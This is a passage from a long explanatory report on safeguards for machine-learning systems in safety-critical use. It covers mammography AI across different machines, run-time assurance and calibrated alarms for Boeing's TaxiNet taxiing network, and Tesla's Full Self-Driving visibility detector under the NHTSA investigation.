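Every mammogram in MASAI came from one model of GE machine. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* quotes an outside expert who lists this among the reasons the results might not carry over to other settings. A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), found large differences between machines when it ran another commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 scans from three makes, all covered by the product's licence.

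The product scores each scan from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose one threshold for all the scans and then a separate one for each machine. The counts below include cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a clear result.

| Machine | Typical (median) score of a cancer found at screening | Cancers flagged with one shared threshold | Cancers flagged with the machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
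| Siemens | 75 | 67 of 74 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 74 | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 28 | 23 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

Radiologists had found 33 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, so the images were clear enough for people to read. Lowering the threshold recovered only four of the cancers the software had missed, which suggests the software was also worse at ranking these scans. The correction that Roschewitz and colleagues propose could not fix a ranking problem. According to an executive at the company, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect this is why the software did worse on the Philips scans, but they cannot rule out other causes, such as the way the Philips machine processes its images.

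The scores could also mislead radiologists, who in this programme read scans from several machines. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on one machine and reassuring on another. Blum and colleagues say that a programme should stop using the software on a machine where adjusting the threshold is not enough.

The effect occurs in more than one product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system did well on past scans from five National Health Service screening services. When 12 sites then ran it alongside normal care, without letting it affect decisions, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. Running the software this way exposes such a shift before it can harm anyone.

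A new version of the software can change the scores as much as a new machine can. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. This looks like an improvement, but it also changes which scans get a second reader, and the MASAI trial tested only version 1.7.

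Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, as saying that the bar to starting is "rather low", since it mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. Lång has also called for continuous monitoring, which the Swiss and Scottish results suggest matters more than installation.

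MASAI therefore supports using the tested version of Transpara on the tested machine, with at least one experienced radiologist reading every scan. It also gives programmes with other machines good reason to try the software, but not to drop the second reader straight away. They first need to measure the software's sensitivity on their own machines, and estimating a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 200 cancers. The Philips machines in the Swiss study recorded 35 cancers in two years, so reaching 200 at that rate would take more than 11 years. Programmes that own the same model could reach that number much sooner by pooling their stored scans, though they might have to check again after an update to the machine's software. In the meantime, they can keep two radiologists reading the scans from that machine.

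## Boeing's taxiing aircraft: a monitor joined to a safe stop

An aircraft that steers the wrong way on the ground can leave the runway within seconds, whereas a breast screening programme may not learn of a missed cancer for two years. But the aircraft can usually brake to a stop, which gives engineers a simple fallback. Researchers have tested both the danger and the fallback with TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military research agency.

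TaxiNet steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-written controller turns those estimates into steering commands. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

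Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the university researchers on the team which images it had used for training, so they did not know where the gaps in the training data were. The team simulated more than 4,000 30-second runs, with random weather and random times during daylight hours. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. To meet the requirement, it had to get within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

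It did so in 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement. The controller therefore worked, and the network's estimates caused the failures.

### Dim light, a shadow and a runway crossing

Two of the causes were easy to find. The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, when the light was dim, but it did well in the late morning. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres from the start, where another runway crosses and the painted markings are obscured.

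The other problem was that the system did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. Dark clouds made its performance worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. The researchers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

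They then ran the simulation with no clouds and a fixed starting position, changing only the time of day. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, and the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were turned off. But an irrelevant tyre mark they had added to the runway in earlier experiments had a negligible effect.

This test proves that the network was sensitive to the shadow, but not that it relied on the shadow as a shortcut. As with Mia's scores after the X-ray machine updates, the network may have been reacting to unfamiliar images.

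The shadow could have been a shortcut, though. The camera is fixed to the aircraft, so at any one time of day the shadow's position in the image depends on the aircraft's heading. A network trained on images from a single hour could use the shadow to estimate the heading, and would then make mistakes at other hours. To prove that the network did this, researchers would have to show that shadow position and heading are linked in the training images. They would also have to move the shadow without moving the aircraft, and check whether the estimated heading changed to match.

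*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) describes an error closer to a shortcut. In its version of TaxiNet, the evening shadow made little difference. But on one runway in the morning, the network mistook a painted strip at the side for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. At night, from the same starting point, the strip was too dim to see and the aircraft taxied safely. A bright painted line is usually the centreline, much as a cow usually stands on grass. Still, a human pilot also looks for a painted line, so the network was using a relevant feature and failing to tell two lines apart.

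From other starting points, the aircraft failed only at night, when darkness hid the centreline. Restricting the system to daylight would therefore have prevented some failures, but not those caused by the side strip.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on the same number of images as before, drawn from a wide range of positions, times and weather.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
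|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Varied conditions, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied conditions, spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied conditions made performance consistent throughout the day and under every type of cloud, but the crossing remained a problem. The version trained with extra images of the crossing rarely left the runway there, but still tended to stray several metres from the line. It also did worse than the general versions on the rest of the runway.

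Other attempts to fix the failure at the crossing hurt performance more. When the researchers enlarged the training set of the network with 82% success by a fifth, using only images of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. Adding the same number of general images instead raised it to 85%.

The strict view recommends retraining, and retraining did remove the problem with shadows. But even the best version failed in one run out of seven. Fremont and colleagues call that clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. An airline that repaired every known fault would still need protection against unknown ones.

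### A trusted system around an untrusted network

Aviation's usual software standard, DO-178C, is close to the strict view because developers must show that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Cofer (2020), in the Collins Aerospace presentation *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that neural networks cannot meet this standard in the usual way because engineers cannot trace anything in a trained network's code back to a requirement. If a network steered by a shadow, engineers could not discover this by reading its code.

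Run-time assurance takes the conditional view. Engineers accept that the network may behave unexpectedly, and build a system around it that keeps the aircraft safe when it does. The idea dates from the 1990s, and a standard for drones, ASTM F3269, set it out in 2017. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, describe the main parts in a draft of the second edition:

- **The complex function** is the untrusted component, such as TaxiNet's network.
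- **The safety monitor** watches that component, or the whole aircraft, for dangerous behaviour.
- **The switch** transfers control when the monitor detects it.
- **The recovery function** is a trusted backup that keeps the aircraft safe, even if it does the job less well.

If the network's task is critical to safety, the other three parts must meet the strictest level of assurance. The standard also requires that, wherever the network operates, a monitor can detect its mistakes and a recovery function can deal with them. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid the network to operate there. At TaxiNet's runway crossing, for example, a monitor that looks for painted lines might fail along with the network, so the designers would need a different kind of monitor.

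In the Collins Aerospace demonstration, three monitors used conventional methods to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The preferred one added up sideways movement from GPS velocity readings. Another detected the centreline in camera images. The third, an inertial monitor, used acceleration readings when the other two were unavailable.

The GPS and inertial monitors can also be wrong, because small errors in their readings accumulate. If the GPS reading of sideways speed is wrong by a constant 0.05 metres per second, the position estimate is wrong by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. If an acceleration reading is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error grows with the square of the time (½ × 0.01 × t²) and reaches 1.5 metres after about 17 seconds. The system therefore used the camera monitor to reset the GPS estimate, and started the inertial estimate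 from the best one available.

The system could order the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and its output helped determine when to resume normal taxiing.

To test the system, the engineers deliberately used a badly trained network that had seen only morning images and ran it at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They also intervened when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon. Cofer presents these as individual examples and gives no success rate.

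Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network. If a conventional program could always find the centreline, the aircraft would not need the network. Monitors and backups can be easier to verify partly because their tasks are simpler. A monitor can be less precise, since it only has to recognise that the aircraft is getting too close to the edge, and the backup only has to stop the aircraft, which takes much less information than steering it.

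Run-time assurance has been used in real aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew for two decades with a neural network helping to control it and a human safety pilot as the backup. They say autonomous flight tests commonly use a person this way. A person watching for trouble can handle many kinds of failure, but such tests don't show that an automatic backup could handle them.

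### Keeping a safe stop within reach

A fallback that starts too late can be dangerous, because an aircraft heading for the edge of the runway at speed may run off it while braking. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) describe a controller that prevents this by planning the stop in advance. They tested it in X-Plane with a similar network they had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The aircraft left the runway in all 20 unprotected runs in which it began to rain.

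The researchers first decided how much error the controller should tolerate. They counted the network as reliable while its position estimate was within 1.3 metres of the truth and its heading estimate within 7 degrees. The aircraft would taxi more cautiously if they allowed larger errors and stop more often if they allowed only smaller ones.

They then defined a recovery set, a group of states in which the aircraft can remain safe without the network. Here it was every state in which the aircraft had stopped within 6 metres of the centreline. To stay there, the aircraft only has to keep its brakes on. Wheel sensors measure the aircraft's speed separately, so the controller still receives it if the network fails.

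Every second, the controller makes two plans for the next few seconds, one for normal taxiing and one for stopping. The stopping plan must keep the aircraft on the runway and end in the recovery set for any true position and heading within the tolerated error. Both plans have the same first action, so if an alarm sounds a second later, the aircraft has already begun the stopping plan and can continue it without using the network's latest estimate.

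Suppose the network places the aircraft 3 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees towards the edge. The true values could be 4.3 metres and 17 degrees. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft covers 5 metres before the fallback can begin, and another 6.25 metres if it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If it keeps going straight, it moves sideways by

(5 + 6.25) × sin 17° = 3.3 metres,

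and stops 7.6 metres from the centreline, which is too far. At 3 metres per second, it would stop 5.8 metres from the line. The controller must therefore slow down or steer back before anything has gone wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also simulated a drone that had to cross a road, with safe landing areas on both sides. Their controller slowed the drone and let it cross only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. With a simpler controller that looked for a landing plan only after the drone's vision failed, the drone came down on the road.

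### Setting the alarm

The stopping plan works only if the alarm sounds by the time the network's error first exceeds the limit. The researchers' alarm used a second network, trained to compress and rebuild the same clear-morning images. This network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so its rebuilding error serves as a score for how unusual an image is.

They set the threshold with conformal calibration, which ranks a new score against scores from earlier failures. In 100 trial runs, they knew the aircraft's true position and could tell when the network first exceeded the error limit. They recorded the alarm score at that moment in every run where it happened. Let n be the number of these recorded scores and δ a chosen level of risk. Ignoring ties, the alarm sounds for a new score if

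(number of recorded scores above the new one + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ.

For example, with 39 recorded scores and a δ of 10%, the alarm sounds unless at least 36 of the 39 scores are higher than the new one. If a new failure comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 40. The alarm misses the failure only if its score is among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4/40, or 10%.

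Sinha and colleagues prove that

probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where D measures how much the failures met in use differ from those in the trial runs. It is the largest difference in probability that the two sets of conditions give to any event. If the conditions are the same, D is zero.

To promise a total risk below some level, the researchers need more than (1 / level) − 1 recorded failures. That means at least 10 failures for a risk of 10%, 100 for 1%, and a million for one in a million. Only about a third of the trial runs included bad conditions, so 100 runs would typically contain no more than about 33 failures. With that many, the researchers could promise a risk of roughly 3% at best.

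The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it does not account for how rarely the network fails. If the network exceeds the error limit in 1 of every 100 runs and the alarm misses 10% of those failures, at most 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, which would still be far too many for an airport.

The researchers then tested the system on 900 new runs. On average, a third of these included one of seven problems: darkness, rain, rain with motion blur, motion blur alone, image noise, snow on the runway, or falling snow. With the total risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway. False alarms, in which the aircraft stopped although the network's error never exceeded the limit, were close to zero even with the risk set at 5%.

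This is a strong result for a simple alarm, and calibrating it took far less data than training the network. But Sinha and colleagues combine the results for all seven problems, so we can't tell how well the alarm worked in rain or darkness alone. If the seven problems caused equal numbers of failures, an alarm could miss 60% of the failures in rain and 1.5% of the others and still miss fewer than 10% overall.

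### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends above all on trial runs in conditions like those the aircraft will later meet. An operator that calibrated the alarm only in rain and snow would have no guarantee in fog. If D is 0.3, a guarantee of 90% safety falls to 60%, and Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can put a tight limit on D without further assumptions.

The alarm responds to unfamiliar images, but a shortcut can fail in a familiar one. A clear morning image with a painted strip at the side might get a normal alarm score while the network follows the wrong line. If the trial runs include enough such failures, calibration lowers the threshold until the alarm catches them. The guarantee still holds, but the aircraft may stop constantly. In the extreme case, where failures get the same scores as normal images, an alarm that catches 90% of failures also sounds for 90%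 of normal images. If the trial runs include no such failures, the alarm may miss them later.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained their alarm on images that would lead the aircraft off the runway. It learned to recognise misleading side markings. They calibrated it to catch 99.5% of dangerous images, then tested it on two unfamiliar runways in the evening, a time of day absent from its training. On a clear evening in Newark, it caught 98.1%, so it missed almost four times the intended share. In San Francisco it caught 99.9%, but only 72% of its judgements were correct because it raised so many false alarms. It also failed to predict many of the errors caused by yellow lines, which none of its training runways had.

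The same researchers tried using disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet as a warning. In some positions all five confidently gave wrong estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The quality of the fallback also matters. Chakraborty and colleagues' system slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for every image that set off the alarm. This cut the share of starting positions from which the aircraft left the runway by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. At 25 images per second, an aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if every image set off the alarm. This slow braking may explain why so many failures remained. Unlike Sinha and colleagues' system, theirs also did not plan its stops in advance.

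Both fallbacks assume that the brakes work and that a stationary aircraft is safe, but an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in the path of another that is about to land. Sinha and colleagues' controller cannot return to normal taxiing after an alarm, so somebody would have to move the aircraft. Air traffic control can keep other aircraft away from a stopped one, but a driverless car may have no safe place to stop.

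### Aviation guidance in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have not yet decided how to approve such a system. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A later proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency published draft guidance for systems that operate with little or no human intervention, which could include an aircraft that taxis itself.

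In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operating conditions, and for ways to detect changes in data or performance after deployment. The agency also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who has to notice a wrong steering estimate and brake within a few seconds illustrates the problem.

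Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operating conditions. This is a lot of work even for taxiing. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a million runs would take about 70 days, although their faster method of mapping failures took about 15 hours.

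Coverage also depends on what the developers think to vary and what the simulator can draw. Fremont and colleagues did not originally list shadows among the conditions to test. They found the problem because they varied the time of day and the clouds, and because their simulator, X-Plane, draws shadows.

The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies writing it, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

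Run-time assurance has an advantage while these questions remain open, because engineers can verify a conventional monitor, switch and braking system by established methods. Those methods cannot fully verify the alarms in the two taxiing studies, because each alarm contains a neural network. Conformal calibration can measure how often such an alarm misses a failure, but only for the kinds of failure that occurred in its trial runs.

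## Tesla's detector of poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, has an alarm that should go off when glare, fog or dust has degraded the car's cameras. The alarm depends on the same cameras it is checking, whereas the preferred monitor on the taxiing aircraft used GPS. The fallback is the driver, so the case tests both a monitor and a human fallback. Nobody has shown that FSD's driving software relies on a shortcut. If it misses a car ahead, it may have learned the wrong cue, or glare may have hidden the car, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

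### Cameras, a detector and a driver

Teslas used to sense the road with both cameras and radar. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching to cameras alone. It developed a "degradation detection system" at that time and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. This account comes from *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed the first stage of an investigation.

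FSD uses the camera images to find other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals, and to plan a path. The driver has to supervise it all the time. The detector is meant to recognise when the images are no longer good enough and alert the driver early enough to respond.

Tesla keeps most of the details confidential, but the regulator's questions reveal some. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train each version and where Tesla set the alarm threshold. The detector therefore seems to be a trained classifier itself, with the usual weaknesses of one.

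The letter defines reduced visibility as a problem the car cannot fix itself. Ordinary rain and darkness do not normally count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

The investigation began in October 2024, after four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD switched on when it entered an area where sun glare, fog, dust or something similar reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Fortune (2024) reports that it happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

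By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, partly because it includes newer models.

In 2024 the agency was investigating whether FSD's engineering controls reacted properly to poor visibility. In its 2026 documents, the agency instead defines the alleged defect as the detector failing to identify a degraded state and warn the driver.

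In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would have made no difference to the other six. A second document with the same title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), opened the engineering analysis and extends the concern to the updated detector as well as the original. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released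 the update or which cars had it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not show how often the detector fails. The agency found these cases because a car had crashed, so a driver who got a timely warning and braked would not appear among them. However, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. The agency's July requests include the miles driven with FSD each month and the detector's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, which would help to estimate how often it fails.

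The evidence shows that the detector can fail in ordinary conditions. On the conditional view, a safeguard has to catch the model's failure in time, so the detector doesn't yet justify relying on FSD in glare, fog or dust.

### How long the driver has

The July letter asks Tesla to split the time before a handover into intervals:

- from the moment the fog, dust or glare first comes into view until the system recognises it
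- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay on or switch off
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system switches off

It also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers by that point and, for each crash, how long before impact the last alert came.

These intervals matter because the car keeps moving through all of them. If v is its speed, a its braking rate, and the t's are the delays before the detector recognises the problem, before the alert appears and before the driver brakes, the car needs

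distance = v × (t_detector + t_alert + t_driver) + v² / 2a

to come to a halt. At 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second), each second of delay adds 29 metres, whether the detector or the driver causes it.

Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that let the driver stop watching the road, provides one legal benchmark. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping by itself. The table compares this 10-second wait with assumed times for an attentive driver and a slightly distracted one. It counts from the moment of the alert and assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

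| Time from alert to braking | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (assumed) | 29 m | 89 m |
| 3 seconds (assumed) | 87 m | 147 m |
| 10 seconds (Regulation 157) | 291 m | 351 m |

If the alert comes two seconds before FSD would hit a stationary car in its lane, the driver has 58 metres in which to react and brake. A driver who brakes after one second still hits the car at about 47 miles an hour, and one who needs three seconds hits it at 65.

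The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as it is uncertain. At 45 miles an hour, the driver who takes three seconds to react needs 89 metres to stop instead of 147. The controller that planned the taxiing aircraft's stop in advance used the same principle. FSD seems to have done something like this at times, because the letter includes a question about changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking and slowing in supposedly poor visibility.

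Stopping is riskier on a road than on a closed runway. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports on two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver-assistance system was on in each car but blacked out the description of what happened, so nobody outside the company can tell whether poor visibility or the detector played a part.

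### Tesla's answers

Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes and the driver alerts. The extension did not cover the request for the four intervals, so the agency should have had those figures since August.

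They do not appear to be public. In early December 2026 the investigation seems still to be open, with no recall announced.

Tesla's earlier answers are mostly secret too. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential forever, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. A later reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

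Some of this is ordinary commercial caution. But it prevents drivers, and researchers who might want to defend the design, from checking whether the safeguard works, which only the regulator can do.

### A monitor that sees what the system sees

A monitor is most useful when it keeps working in the conditions that make the main system fail. Tesla's detector has to use a camera's images to detect that the same camera is missing something.

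The detector can sometimes identify poor visibility. Strong glare turns part of the image white and thick fog removes most of the contrast, and a classifier can learn to recognise both. Moderate haze is harder to detect because it may hide a grey car 150 metres away but leave the nearby road looking normal. The image is then almost the same as one of an empty road in the same haze, so the detector has no sign that a car is missing.

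Suppose FSD loses the car ahead in 1% of its encounters with glare, and the detector misses 10% of all encounters with glare. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. But if the detector misses half of the encounters in which FSD loses the car, both happen in 1 of every 200. The detector's overall miss rate could still be 10%, so a test that measured only that rate would not reveal the difference.

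The dependence could also work in Tesla's favour. If FSD loses track of cars only in the strongest glare, which the detector recognises best, the two would fail together less often than 1 in 1,000. The crashes suggest that this isn't always so, but someone would have to compare the two sets of failures over many encounters to settle the question.

False alarms limit what Tesla can gain by making the detector more sensitive. If the cameras are badly degraded in one minute out of every 1,000, a detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes gives about ten false alarms for each real problem. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a car that slowed each time would annoy them and might surprise the traffic behind. The letter asks Tesla which trade-offs it saw when it reduced false alarms, particularly whether the detector then missed more real problems.

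An independent sensor, such as radar, would help. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light, and sun glare doesn't affect them. If the radar detected a vehicle ahead and the cameras did not, the disagreement would be a reason to slow down and alert the driver. Radar is good at finding vehicles, which FSD failed to do in the further crashes. It is worse at finding pedestrians, so it might not have saved the one in Arizona.

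Some independent checks don't need radar. The time, the car's position and its heading are enough to work out when a low sun will shine into the front cameras, before any image shows it.

### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has publicly defended the camera-only design for years. He argues that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so a car with cameras on all sides and a good enough neural network should be able to drive too. He also argues that two kinds of sensor will sometimes disagree, and the software must then choose which to rely on. In his view, cameras give so much more detail than radar that carmakers do better to improve the cameras than to add radar. Radar can also mistake a bridge or an overhead sign for an obstacle, and braking for no reason on a motorway may cause a crash.

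Tesla also says it has improved the cameras themselves. On an earnings call in April 2025 it described "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. It is meant to give the network the sensor's raw light readings before ordinary image processing washes out the detail. That could well help with glare, but it should help less with fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. The regulator has asked for the test results and for a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature.

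The comparison with human eyes is a fair argument about driving, but it has little bearing on monitoring. Human drivers can usually tell when they cannot see, and they slow down. Disagreement between sensors is also less of a problem for a monitor than for steering, because a monitor can warn someone without working out which sensor is right. Tesla can answer that too many of those warnings would be false, which may have been true with the coarse radar in its older cars.

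Tesla's internal views may have been less uniform. One of the documents it gave the regulator is called "Radar Saves Us". In its letter, the regulator said the document appears particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone, and asked for every related email, test and report. The document is not public, and its conclusions can't be inferred from its title.

### Whether the driver is ready

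The best argument for a human fallback here is that a driver who is watching the road can tell in most fog that conditions are bad, without a detector. Hospital staff get no such warning when a chest drain has caused a model's error, because nothing about the X-ray looks wrong.

A driver who can see the fog doesn't know how well the cameras work in it. Someone with sunglasses and a sun visor may have a clear view of the car ahead when FSD can no longer detect it, and will expect FSD to brake. In other cases, the low sun dazzles the driver too, so the driver is least able to take over when FSD can't see. The July letter says that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they had to act themselves.

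The alert became less noticeable in 2024. According to NHTSA, an update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, so a driver looking away from the screen could miss it. The agency wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether Tesla tested its effect on drivers. If most alerts had been false, making them less noticeable might have been reasonable, but it would also have made the real ones easier to miss.

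Tesla's public statements may encourage drivers to pay less attention. The letter lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, someone asked whether a recent version allowed texting while driving, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

In 2025 the agency also questioned a feature that seemed to recommend FSD to drivers when the car detected signs of drowsiness. Topka, who directs its defects office, wrote to Tesla that this would promote the system to people who might be unable to supervise it. A tired driver may well be safer with FSD for most of a journey, but when the cameras fail, that driver is the only safeguard left.

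Tesla also monitors whether drivers are paying attention. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked the regulator whether this monitoring works. The 43 videos show that the car does not always prevent drivers from falling asleep, though not how often this happens.

### Who is the fallback under the rules

The car industry's standard for driving automation, SAE J3016, sorts systems into levels by what they are designed to do, not how well they do it.

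| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system | The system, within its operating conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system, wherever a person could drive |

Tesla's system is at Level 2, so the driver must be ready to take over at any moment, with or without an alert. A Level 3 driver may look away and gets a warning period before having to take over. A Level 2 driver who looks away needs just as much time to recover, but the system doesn't provide it because it is designed for a driver who is always watching the road.

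The US regulator treats the failure to warn the driver as a possible defect in its own right, even at Level 2. A manufacturer could argue that the detector is an optional extra and that the driver is to blame for any crash, but the regulator does not seem to accept this.

US law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and sell them without government approval. When the investigation opened, Fortune reported that no federal regulations dealt specifically with autonomous vehicles, which only had to meet broader safety rules. The agency's main power over a system like FSD is to investigate defects after sale and seek a recall.

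The most direct remedy would be an operational design domain that excludes glare, fog and dust. That would rule out much ordinary driving, since NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) calls such conditions "relatively common". It would also be difficult to enforce. A clinic can check for ink before it takes a photograph, but a car can turn into the sun or enter fog mid-journey, and unless the driver notices, only the detector can enforce the limit.

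### Approval in Europe

European countries require approval before sale, and UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems. It keeps the driver responsible throughout and requires the car to check that the driver stays engaged. Manufacturers must describe the system's limits. The system must inform the driver when it detects that it has reached one, so the warning depends on how well it detects them.

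The Netherlands approved FSD under this regulation in April 2026. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so Europeans cannot see how it judged the detector either.

One country's approval can lead to approval across the EU if enough member states vote for it. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to this in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), warning that a committee that meets in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national decision.

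The vote has not yet taken place. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the European Commission moved the meeting to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says that member states may vote then on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before the system can get EU-wide approval.

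## Driverless cars: a wrong assumption and fallbacks that failed

Unlike a Tesla, a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When its software is unsure, it has to stop, pull over or ask a remote worker for help, and each of these fallbacks has failed on public roads. Nobody has shown that a learned shortcut caused the failures, but a car that relied on one would need the same fallbacks. The closest thing to a learned shortcut was a misleading cue used by an Uber test car, which still had a safety driver, but engineers had chosen that cue themselves.

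### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

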